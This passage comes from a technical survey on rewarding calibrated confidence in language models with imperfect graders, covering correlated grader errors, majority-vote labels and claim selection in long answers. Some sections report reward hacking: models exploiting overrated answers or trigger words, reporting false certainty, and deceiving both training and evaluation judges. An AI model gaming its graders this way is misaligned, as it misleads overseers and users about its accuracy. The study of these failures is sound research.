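A common way to reduce wrongful rejections is to have a language model recheck every answer that the rules reject. *From Accuracy to Robustness* recommends this hybrid when rules alone miss too many correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that it raised accuracy by 2.3 points, and that a similar system with a small checking model raised it by 2.6 to 2.8 points.

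The trade can make reported confidence less accurate. On MATH-500, the rules accepted no wrong answers, so a hybrid would send every wrong answer to the language model. The language model in the table above would accept 33.6% of them. On a question with p = 0.3, the trained model would report 0.27 under the rules alone and about 0.54 under the hybrid, assuming the hybrid accepts every right answer. A checking model with a much lower α would avoid this, but α was not reported for the similar system.

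Feng and colleagues reduced wrongful rejections with little increase in wrongful acceptances. Their grader, FactForm, accepts an answer that matches a reference. Otherwise it uses evidence found by searching with the question alone, so the answer can't influence the search. Scores range from 0 to 1. On average, right answers fell 0.082 short of 1 and wrong answers scored 0.073. Using these averages as β and α, the best report is 0.33 at p = 0.3 and 0.83 at p = 0.9. Both are closer to p than the best reports under any grader in the table, although the rules come almost as close at p = 0.3.

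### A grader that reads the confidence

So far the grader's verdict has not depended on the reported confidence. If the grader is a language model that reads the whole response, a confident tone may sway it. Suppose it makes no other errors and accepts an answer with probability p + γq, where q is the reported confidence and γ measures its influence. The expected combined reward, 2qa − q², becomes

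2q(p + γq) − q² = 2pq − (1 − 2γ)q²

which is highest at q = p/(1 − 2γ), or at certainty if that value exceeds 1. With p = 0.6 and γ = 0.1, the model reports 0.75, and the grader accepts the answer 67.5% of the time. The report now matches neither the truth nor the grader's verdicts.

| True chance | Report that matches the grader's verdicts | Best report, combined reward | Acceptance at that report |
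|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.675 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The second column shows p/(1 − γ), the only report that equals the probability of acceptance it produces. The model earns more reward by reporting higher confidence than this, because higher confidence makes the grader more likely to accept the answer. Under the Brier score alone, with no separate point for acceptance, the best report is (p − γ/2)/(1 − 2γ). This is 0.69 at p = 0.6, so most of the excess over p/(1 − γ) comes from that point.

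The theory of proper scoring rules excludes this situation by assuming that the forecaster can't influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy made this assumption explicitly in 1956. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues proved that without it, every strictly proper rule has cases in which the report with the best expected score differs from the event's probability once that report is made. Under mild conditions, a best report strictly between 0 and 1 almost never matches that probability.

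For events with two outcomes, they also construct rules under which the best report is as close as desired to one that comes true, provided the forecaster's influence is limited. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also proposes a class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate the outcome. But in the example, a rule that only makes the report come true would lead to a report of 0.67, even though the answer has a 60% chance of being correct.

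The first direct evidence of such influence came from reward models. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) attached a high or a low confidence score to the same response and compared the rewards. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B gave the high-confidence version a higher reward in 97% of cases for good responses and 87% for bad ones. Without confidence scores, it scored the better of two responses higher 92% of the time. This fell to 41% when the better response had low confidence attached and the worse one had high confidence. A second model, Tulu-2-DPO-7B, scored the high-confidence version higher only about 60% of the time.

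Newer reward models have the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers. The models' accuracy in picking the correct answer dropped by 22.6% on average. All five also scored a plain wrong answer higher than a hedged wrong one. Removing the direction in the models' activations that corresponds to hedging reduced the bias significantly.

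Language models that judge factual answers seem to have improved more. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found them biased against uncertain wording, while human judges in the same test were not. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested three more recent models on 500 pairs, each with a hedged correct answer and an assertive wrong one. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer in 99.0% of pairs, Gemma 4 26B in 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b in 92.4%. When the models reviewed their own verdicts for bias, the figures rose to 99.4%, 96.2% and 96.2%. These tests compared two answers to factual questions with clear solutions, so they don't give a value of γ for a grader that accepts or rejects one answer at a time.

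The direct remedy is to hide the confidence from the grader. This sets γ to zero and makes the best report the ordinary acceptance probability again. A string match on the final answer does this automatically. Leng and colleagues did it for reward models by deleting the stated confidence before scoring the response, and found better calibration than with standard PPO. However, they then adjusted the reward in proportion to the difference between the confidence and one half. As with the linear score, the best report under this adjustment is always 0 or 1. A Brier penalty computed after the grader's verdict would avoid this.

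The grader should see only the question, the final answer and any reference material. If it also reads the reasoning, deleting the confidence number isn't enough, because the model may write there that it is certain or that it is guessing. Hiding the model's confidence is easy when the answer is short, but in a long explanation "probably" may be part of the claim itself, and deleting it would change what the grader has to judge.

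## What happens when the grader's errors are correlated?

Random grading errors average out over many responses and leave the order of a model's confidences unchanged, but correlated errors may not average out and may change that order. If a question's reference answer is wrong, the grader misgrades every response to that question. A grader trained on much the same data as the model tends to accept the model's mistakes. And when a grader overrates some type of answer, training teaches the model to give more answers of that type, so the errors become more frequent.

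### Wrong reference answers

Sixteen grades for one question usually carry less information than sixteen grades for different questions. If the errors in k grades have an average correlation of ρ, the grades are together worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 16 responses and a correlation of 0.3, this is 2.9. Sampling 64 responses raises it only to 3.2, and no number of responses can raise it above 1/ρ, or 3.3.

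*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.53 between the grader's errors within a group, measured in about 25,000 groups of eight responses to mathematics problems. At that correlation, eight grades give about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was near zero for answers with units and 0.69 for answers with square roots, probably because responses to the same question tend to share a notation that the grader handles badly. Part of the correlation may only reflect that some questions are harder than others, an effect Xin did not separate out.

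A wrong reference answer is the extreme case. The grader rejects every right answer to that question, in every sample and every epoch (pass through the training data). If the model learns to recognise the question, it scores best by reporting 0 confidence in the right answer. If it can't distinguish such questions from others, the errors lower its confidence on all questions, as random rejections do.

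Such errors are common. Gupta and Joshi cite error rates of 11% for the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and about 20% for PRM800K, a dataset of graded reasoning steps. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* reports that 372 of 600 questions asking for a database query needed correction. Training on the uncorrected versions lowered accuracy by 5% to 12% across five models.

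Subtracting the group's mean reward removes some shared errors, but it works better for training accuracy than for training confidence. Suppose the grader is lenient on one question, which raises every answer's chance of acceptance by e, whether the answer is right or wrong. A reward for correctness alone rises by e on average for every response, and the subtraction removes this increase. The combined reward is 2qz − q², where q is the response's stated confidence and z is the grader's verdict, so it rises on average by 2qe, which is larger for more confident responses. The subtraction leaves 2e(q − the group's mean confidence), which pushes confidence up. If the grader accepts every answer to a question, the model still learns to report certainty from the combined reward, even though it would learn nothing from a reward for correctness alone.

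Subtracting the group's mean reward can't remove an error that reverses every verdict in the group. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, show that such an error reverses the sign of each advantage. When it affects a random share φ of groups, the expected update is 1 − 2φ times the error-free one, so learning slows but keeps its direction if φ is below one half. In their training of Qwen3-8B on programming problems, reversing 20% of groups left the validation score within one point of the error-free run, although the confidence interval included a loss of almost three points.

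However, Plesner and colleagues redrew the reversals each time a question came up, whereas a wrong reference answer stays wrong. The reversals also change the best report exactly as independent errors do. Correlation within groups changes only how many questions the model needs to learn that report.

### When the grader and the model make the same mistakes

Language models often share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of highly accurate models from different companies. Wrong reference answers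 may explain some of this agreement, because two models that both give the true answer are then counted as sharing a mistake.

Kim and colleagues also used some of the models as judges, counting an answer as correct if it matched the judge's own. The judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company.

It is less clear that judges favour their own family for other reasons. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while Llama and Mistral models showed no preference for their families. Among 20 judges in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), 8 favoured their own output, 9 marked it down and 3 showed little bias either way. In a medical test, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did.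 Hiding which model had written the answer removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges were mostly responding to the answer itself.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and shares some mistakes with its grader. On 70 questions, the model is right 90% of the time and the grader makes no errors. On the other 30, the model always gives a wrong answer based on a common misconception, and the grader accepts it 90% of the time. The best-scoring confidence report is then 0.9 on all 100 questions, although only 63% of the answers are right. If the model initially reported 0.5 on the 30 it always gets wrong, training raises this to 0.9.

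Correcting with an average error rate again makes the reports right only on average. The grader accepts 27 of the 37 wrong answers, or 73%. Correcting with this rate lowers every report from 0.9 to 0.63, both for answers that are right 90% of the time and for answers that are never right.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* describes an experiment close to this case. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on reference answers that were all wrong and came from the model's own earlier mistakes. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 9 points lower than with correct references, but its average reward was 149% higher because the model already tended to give those wrong answers. The experiment did not train the model to report confidence, but a scoring rule with these references would have rewarded high confidence in the model's mistakes.

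### Majority-vote labels

When no reference answers are available, the model can grade itself. It answers each question several times, and training treats the most common answer as correct. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits this method's errors into two parts. One is chance variation in the sample, which more responses reduce. The other arises when the model's most probable answer is wrong, and more responses make it worse. If a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 40% of the time, the most common answer has a 40% chance of being right with one response, 21% with 15 and about 5% with 63.

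Majority labels can still raise accuracy. Gupta and Joshi report a run in which 37% of the labels were right at the start but 92% of the rewards were, because most wrong answers also differed from the wrong majority and so correctly went unrewarded. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, add that a wrong label barely affects its own question, since updates from the rest of the batch outweigh it. The errors that wrong labels introduce into the updates point in unrelated directions across questions and largely cancel. In five models, the expected update from majority labels pointed in the same direction as the one from true labels, within measurement error. Randomly flipping up to 30% of the true labels didn't change the direction either, but flipping the same share by a common rule did.

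This cancellation probably doesn't extend to confidence. The most common answer is always at least as common as the correct one, so the acceptance rate under majority voting is never below the model's accuracy on a question. If the confidence reward grades answers against the majority label, every wrong majority pushes average confidence up. Larger batches don't remove these errors because they all go in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues did not test a reward for confidence.

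*TTCL* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a milder target for test-time calibration learning. An answer that appears in 5 of 8 responses gets a confidence target of 0.625, and the reward is minus the squared gap between the reported confidence and this target. A separate reward trains the answer to match the majority. The model trains on the test questions without their labels. The table shows Qwen3-8B before and after this training, scored against the true answers.

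| Test questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.4% → 89.0% | 0.18 → 0.13 | 0.72 → 0.83 |
| AIME 2024 | 21.7% → 30.8% | 0.75 → 0.12 | 0.64 → 0.88 |
| Natural Questions | 9.6% → 14.8% | 0.87 → 0.19 | 0.62 → 0.75 |
| SimpleQA | 2.2% → 3.5% | 0.91 → 0.35 | 0.56 → 0.62 |

Agreement is thus a useful signal when wrong answers differ, and much better than an untrained model's confidence. It fails when the model repeats the same wrong answer. On SimpleQA, the remaining error of 0.35 must be almost entirely overconfidence, because a model that is right 3.5% of the time can't be underconfident by much.

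Zhang and colleagues prove that their calibration objective differs from the ideal one by at most 2ε, where ε is the average gap between an answer's share of the responses and its true chance of being right. But if the model always gives the same wrong answer, ε is 1 and the bound is 2, which guarantees nothing because both objectives lie between 0 and 1.

The method also has a feedback loop. Training towards the majority answer makes responses agree more, which raises the confidence targets, and the model may end up giving one wrong answer with confidence near 1. Zhang and colleagues therefore take the targets from a stored record of earlier answer shares, which moves only part of the way towards the current shares after each epoch. This slows the loop but doesn't correct a wrong majority. For example, if a wrong answer starts with a share of 0.4, the model soon gives it every time, and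 the record moves 10% of the way per epoch, then the target reaches 0.79 after ten epochs.

Longer training with majority labels often ends in collapse. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports early gains followed by collapse when a model derives rewards from its own outputs. Gupta and Joshi cite one of its majority-vote runs, in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within 260 steps while the reward kept rising.

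Discarding questions whose majority answer is wrong can create a different problem by removing the examples that could teach the model to report low confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) applied such a filter before training Gemma 3 4B to imitate confidence targets. It kept 1,107 of 2,000 questions, nearly all with a target of 95%, so the model's best strategy was to write 95% every time.

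Grading by majority vote can also distort confidence. If 70% of people would accept an answer, the majority label is always "accept", so the best report is 1. If one randomly chosen person grades the answer instead, the best report is 0.7. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) found that using one random human label per example brought the ECE within 0.6 percentage points of that from using all the labels.

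### Answers that the grader overrates

Suppose a grader always accepts right answers, and the model can give one of two answers to a question. Answer A is right 60% of the time, and when it is wrong, the grader accepts it 2% of the time. Answer B is right only 10% of the time, but it looks convincing, and when it is wrong, the grader accepts it 80% of the time.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
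| Chance of being right | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Acceptance probability, and best report | 0.608 | 0.82 |
| Best expected combined reward | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Expected reward for the same report under a perfect grader | 0.36 | −0.51 |

The model gets a higher reward by giving answer B and reporting 0.82. A reward for correctness alone would also favour B, so the scoring rule doesn't cause this preference, but it does train the model to report high confidence in an answer that is usually wrong. If the same grader measures calibration, it marks 82% of the answers correct and the ECE is 0, although the true gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.72.

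An early check of the grader would greatly underestimate how often it later accepts wrong answers. If the model gives answer A 95% of the time at first, the grader accepts about 10% of wrong answers, but it accepts 80% of them once the model always gives B. Correcting the reward with the early 10% figure lowers the reward-maximizing confidence for B only from 0.82 to 0.80, and B still earns more than A.

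Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, observed this kind of drift in controlled experiments. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using graders with built-in errors. One grader also accepted answers close to the right one. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, and accuracy stopped improving. Another grader accepted any response containing the word "python". One model learned to write what looked like code with an arbitrary result, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate grader, according to Gupta and Joshi.

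The grader's initial error rate did not predict how bad the results would be. A grader that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse results. The effect of trigger words and phrases depended on how often the model already produced them and whether they tended to accompany right answers. Phrases that went with wrong answers caused collapse if they were frequent and tended to disappear if they were rare.

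If Egashira and colleagues had trained confidence, the model with 0.6% accuracy would have learned to report certainty, because a reported confidence of 1 scores best once the grader accepts every response.

### Using other models as graders

A grader from another family should share fewer of the model's mistakes, and a panel of several should do better still, though the gain from a panel is small. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, so even a unanimous verdict shouldn't count as certain. The panel was not significantly better than its best member, and smarter ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of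 the gap to independent voting.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was higher among the most accurate models, even those from different companies.

Other models can still be better graders than the model itself. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) fine-tuned a model on its own solutions, keeping only those whose answers matched a label. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 4.5 points with labels from a consensus of other models, 1.5 points with the model's own majority vote and 5.5 points with the true answers. For a larger, seven-billion-parameter model, the consensus beat the majority vote on only one of three benchmarks. These comparisons did not measure confidence.

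A different grader also helps with evaluation if it doesn't make the same errors. Suppose a second grader accepts 5% of wrong B answers. It then accepts 14.5% of all B answers, and the reported 0.82 is clearly too high. If it accepts 60% of the wrong ones, it accepts 64% of all B answers, and the gap looks like 0.18 instead of 0.72. Training can also produce answers that fool both graders. Gupta and Joshi describe models that trained against a reasoning judge and learned to deceive both that judge and the separate one used for evaluation.

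### Auditing a sample by hand

Human checks avoid this problem if the checkers work out for themselves whether each answer is right. For the model that reports 0.82 confidence on B answers, checking 20 of them is enough, since about 2 will be right instead of the 16 or so that its confidence implies. Smaller gaps require more checks, and an audit needs about 200 randomly chosen answers from the trained model to tell a true accuracy of 0.85 from a reported 0.90. Those answers should come from different questions because errors within a question are correlated.

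Kohli cites a theorem by Dorner and colleagues that if a language model judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction can cut the number of trusted human labels needed by more than half.

A few trusted grades during training can protect accuracy. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, true labels for 20% of the problems kept majority-vote training from collapsing when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. Egashira and colleagues alternated a faulty grader with an accurate one. Using the accurate grader on every tenth step was mostly enough to prevent a plateau, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases, the faulty grader still came to accept every response, because the model learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning.

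The same schedule would leave confidence too high. If the faulty grader accepts everything and the accurate one grades every tenth step, the best report is 0.9 + 0.1p, or 0.96 for an answer that is right 60% of the time. With the accurate grader on every second step, it is still 0.80. Training the confidence tokens only on the accurate grades would bring the best report back to 0.60, and the other steps could still train the answer. This needs testing, since the confidence tokens would then have far fewer training examples.

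### Peer prediction

Peer prediction, which Miller and colleagues introduced in 2005, needs no trusted grader. It scores each report by how well that report predicts the one given by another, randomly chosen participant. According to *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), if everyone has the same prior beliefs, honest reporting is the best response when the others also report honestly. But participants may score just as well if they all give uninformative reports. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies the method to evaluating and training language models, and reports that it resists deception by strong models.

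The usual guarantee assumes that the models' signals are independent given the right answer, as *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) states explicitly. The shared mistakes that Kim and colleagues measured violate this assumption. If a second model has the same misconception as the first and gives the same wrong answer 80% of the time, a proper scoring rule applied to its agreement rewards the first model for reporting a confidence of 0.8 in that answer, just as a grader with the same misconception would.

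## Does a model free to choose its claims learn to make easy ones?

When a language model writes a biography, it chooses which statements the reward will score. It can give an exact date of birth, give only the decade, or leave the date out. A weather forecaster can't do this, because someone else chooses the event to be forecast.

A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best policy for a given event, but it doesn't make all events equally rewarding. An honest report on an event with probability p has expected reward W(p), derived in the section on deliberately wrong answers. A model that can also choose the event does best with one that has a high W(p). Under the combined reward, W(p) = p², so claims that are more likely to be true have a higher expected reward.

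Switching to another strictly proper rule doesn't remove the preference, because any single rule that rewards honesty also rewards some claims more than others. The second derivative of W is positive and equals the size of h(p), which determines how strongly the reward pushes a report towards the truth. For the combined reward, it is 2. If W were flat, every claim would get the same reward, but h would be zero and the model would have no incentive to report honestly.

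### Three claims about one person

Suppose a model could say that someone was an engineer, worked in Lyon and was born in 1931. These claims are independent and have probabilities of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5, which the model reports honestly. The table gives the expected reward under four ways of combining the claims.

| Reward | First claim only | First two | All three | No claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
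| Average combined reward | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.62 | undefined |
| Sum of combined rewards | 0.98 | 1.62 | 1.87 | 0 |
| Sum of Brier scores | −0.01 | −0.17 | −0.42 | 0 |
| One point if no claim is wrong | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 1 |

Under the average, an extra claim helps only if its p² exceeds the current average, so the model does best by making only its surest claim. The average of no claims is undefined, so the designer has to choose a reward for making none. If that reward is 0, the model still does better by making a claim. Under the sum of Brier scores, making no claims scores better than making any claim that isn't certain.

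The all-or-nothing reward also favours saying little or nothing. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes such a reward, in which a verifier checks whether the response contradicts any of the retrieved documents.

The sum of combined rewards has the opposite fault, since any claim with some chance of being right adds to it. The model can even earn reward for one fact several times. If it is certain of the century of birth, 90% sure of the decade and 50% sure of the year, stating all three earns 1 + 0.81 + 0.25 = 2.06, compared with 0.25 for the year alone. If it can make only one of these claims, either the century or the decade earns more than the year.

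### Easy claims within a group

All the responses in a GRPO group answer the same prompt. If the prompt asks about a famous person, every response tends to score well, but subtracting the group's mean removes the benefit of an easy prompt. The update still compares easy claims with hard ones made in response to the same prompt.

Suppose one response makes only the first claim, another makes all three, and every claim is correct. Under the average combined reward, the short response scores 1.00 and the full one 0.90, because a correct claim made with 50% confidence scores only 0.75. The update makes the full response less likely, although it contains no errors. If these two responses are the whole group, dividing by the standard deviation increases the size of their advantages from about ±0.05 to ±1.

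The same preference is harmless when a question has a short answer, because every response addresses the same question. The model then favors the answer it considers most likely to be correct, as intended. Tan and colleagues trace the closest earlier theory to Shuford and coauthors (1966). In that paper's setting, restated for language models, the model gives several possible answers and a confidence for each.

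The problem returns if the grader accepts vague answers. A model asked for a year of birth could answer "in the 1930s" and earn 0.81 on average instead of 0.25. The grader would overrate an uninformative answer, but the answer would be true, unlike the overrated answers in the previous section.

### Confidence in every sentence

*LoVeC* (Long-form Verbalized Confidence; Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of a scoring rule on long text. It trained two models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, to write a paragraph about a person or thing and to give a confidence from 0 to 10 after each sentence. In the GRPO version, a frozen copy of the model checks each sentence against retrieved evidence. The reward is a rescaled log score, averaged over the sentences, plus a small bonus for correctness.

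That average should favour easy sentences. Under the code in the paper's appendix, a sentence with a 99% chance of being right has a maximum expected reward of about 32.5, compared with 29.5 at 80% and 27.7 at 50%. A plainly false sentence with confidence 0 would get 31.6, more than the sentence at 80%, so the bonus is too small to rule out deliberate errors. The code also raises the log score to the power 1.5, which makes the rule slightly improper. For a sentence with an 80% chance of being right, the best confidence to report is about 0.82 instead of 0.80, a difference that hardly matters on a scale with eleven values.

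On WildHallu, a set of topics from real chatbot conversations, GRPO with a log-score reward reduced Llama's calibration error from 0.152 to 0.025 when the model rated fixed text. With a squared-error reward, the error was 0.087. Both scoring rules are proper, so properness alone can't explain why the log score gave the lower error.

Zhang and colleagues tested each model on sentences it wrote itself and on fixed text from the original model. Comparing the two can serve as a control. If training teaches a model to choose easier claims, its Brier penalty should be lower on its own text than on the fixed text, because p(1 − p) shrinks as claims become more certain. Models trained with DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses, provide another control. Both responses in each pair had the same sentences and differed only in their confidences, so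 this training did not reward models for their choice of claims. The table shows the Brier penalty on fixed text, then on the model's own text.

| Model and training | WildHallu | Biographies | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GRPO | 0.057, 0.060 | 0.085, 0.101 | 0.113, 0.101 |
| Llama, DPO | 0.060, 0.063 | 0.090, 0.092 | 0.096, 0.103 |
| Gemma, GRPO | 0.073, 0.043 | 0.107, 0.083 | 0.131, 0.085 |
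| Gemma, DPO | 0.041, 0.045 | 0.075, 0.066 | 0.116, 0.095 |
| Gemma, imitation only | 0.080, 0.073 | 0.188, 0.115 | 0.258, 0.194 |

Llama shows no consistent sign of selecting easier claims. After GRPO, Gemma's penalty is lower on its own text in all three datasets, and by more than after DPO. This could be a sign of selection, but the version of Gemma trained only by imitation has an even larger gap on biographies and PopQA, and no reward had shaped its choice of claims. Something other than the reward, such as the model's familiarity with the text, can therefore produce such a gap.

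Zhang and colleagues also looked for reward hacking in Llama's responses on WildHallu. After GRPO, responses averaged 131 words, compared with 134 for the original model, and the factuality score was 0.73, compared with 0.72. A strong shift to easy claims should have raised factuality more, so these figures are decent evidence against one. They don't rule out a small shift, or a shift in Gemma, for which the paper gives no such figures.

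They did not measure how difficult or specific the claims were. They could have mixed claims from before and after training and had an outside model estimate the probability that each was true. If the later claims got higher estimates on the same topics, training would have made the claims easier.

### Confidence in the steps of a solution

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* avoids most of the selection problem by grading only the final answer, so the question determines which claim is scored. The model writes a mathematical solution in steps and gives a confidence for each step. Training takes either the product or the minimum of these confidences and applies the combined reward to the result.

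Adding a trivial step with confidence 1 changes neither the product nor the minimum of the step confidences, so padding doesn't increase the reward. However, the reward doesn't determine the confidence of each step. Under the product, two steps at 0.71 each score about the same as one at 1 and one at 0.5. Ten steps at 0.8 give a product of only 0.11, so a model can give a wrong answer roughly the right low confidence while being overconfident in every step. Using the minimum counters this, because at least one step must then have low confidence.

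The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct this way and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. GPT-5 judged whether each step was correct. They measured calibration error with a smoothed version of ECE.

| Training | Final answers correct | Steps correct | Calibration error, steps | AUROC, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.1% | 55.8% | 0.456 | 0.617 |
| Product | 38.5% | 49.7% | 0.311 | 0.741 |
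| Minimum | 38.4% | 53.7% | 0.258 | 0.788 |

The share of correct steps fell slightly even though more final answers were right, so there is no sign that the model padded its solutions with easy steps. But the researchers did not measure how hard the steps were, and the model controls how much goes into each one. In the paper's sample output, a single step with confidence 1 contains the whole derivation.

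They also tried using PPO's second model, which predicts the reward, as a source of confidence for each step. Its prediction dropped when the solution reached a contradiction rather than at the earlier step that contained the mistake. It was predicting whether the final answer would be right, as it had been trained to.

### What rewards for factual text do

The clearest evidence that models choose easier claims comes from training in which the model doesn't state its confidence. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write long factual answers using mean-centred GRPO. An automatic checker split each answer into claims and searched the web for supporting evidence. The main reward was precision, computed as F/(T + 1), where F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. Some runs added a reward for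 detail, proportional to log(1 + F), or a reward for relevance, given when a judge preferred the model's answer to a reference answer.

The table averages results over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the answer to one from the untrained model.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
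| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Adding the reward for detail raised both precision and the number of supported claims, but the answers did worse with the judge. Chen and colleagues found that the model was adding general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. In an early run, when asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about him, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

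Chen and colleagues also report that a reward for factuality alone can lead to much shorter answers. That didn't happen in the run with precision alone, where the number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0. The extra 1 in the denominator may have helped, because with it, a single correct claim scores only 0.5, while nine correct claims score 0.9.

In other projects, models did become less informative. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the model learned to avoid errors by giving overly brief or uninformative answers. This isn't inevitable. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) trained models on pairs of responses ranked by factuality, and these models often made fewer errors and stated more correct facts.

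### Listing the claims in advance

The simplest way to put the model back in a forecaster's position is to have someone else choose the claims. Suppose the three claims about the engineer are on a list, and the reward is the sum of the scores for listed claims divided by three, however many the model makes. Making only the first claim then earns 0.33 and making all three earns 0.62, so the short response no longer earns more. Unlisted claims earn nothing, and "born in the 1930s" doesn't count as giving the year.

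*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a checklist of facts prepared before training. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote a rubric for each question, listing the required and optional points a useful answer should cover. They found that strict rewards for supported claims reduced coverage, while rewarding only rubric coverage improved it but led to more unsupported claims. One would expect that increase if false statements outside the rubric weren't penalized. A list therefore needs a separate penalty for unlisted errors, but that penalty again encourages the model to say nothing about points the list doesn't include.

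Lists also require a person or model to know beforehand what a good answer contains. This is feasible for exam questions but much harder for open-ended requests, where the most useful fact may be one that nobody thought to list.

### Paying for detail

Designers can instead subtract a constant penalty for each claim, which *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) does to stop the model from adding many poor ones. If we apply a penalty of 0.25 to the sum of combined rewards, a claim is worth making only when p² exceeds 0.25, which means p must be above 0.5. This discourages doubtful claims but not trivial ones, which still earn 0.75 each.

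Rewarding detail has worked only partly. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* separately tested a reward for the number of claims relative to the original model's response and a reward for answers that a judge found more informative. The first made the model write more claims but somewhat reduced its accuracy, and the second barely changed the number of claims.

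A vague claim counts as much as a precise one, so the reward must penalise vagueness separately. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to describe images, allows one to three uncertain phrases in a typical caption, then multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks with each further phrase. This penalty would be a poor fit for training confidence because it also penalises honest doubt.

A vague claim may be what the user wants, though. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) rewrites claims to be less specific until they reach a chosen level of factuality. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) trains a model to meet a level of factuality set by the user, with examples that drop as little low-confidence content as possible. When users required complete factuality, 23.6% of the trained model's responses contained only verified facts, compared with none of the untrained model's. Both methods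 use supervised training, so the designer, rather than a reward, determines which details the model gives up.

### Scoring against a baseline forecast

Another option is to reward the model only for improving on a baseline forecast, such as one from a smaller model given the claim but little information about the person. The reward is the baseline's Brier penalty minus that of the model being trained. If the baseline probability is b, the average reward for an honest report is (p − b)². The baseline doesn't depend on the report, so the rule stays strictly proper.

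| Claim | True chance | Baseline | Expected gain | Gain minus one point if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was an engineer | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.002 | −0.01 |
| Worked in Lyon | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Was born in 1931 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.30 |
| Worked in Paris (false) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.91 |

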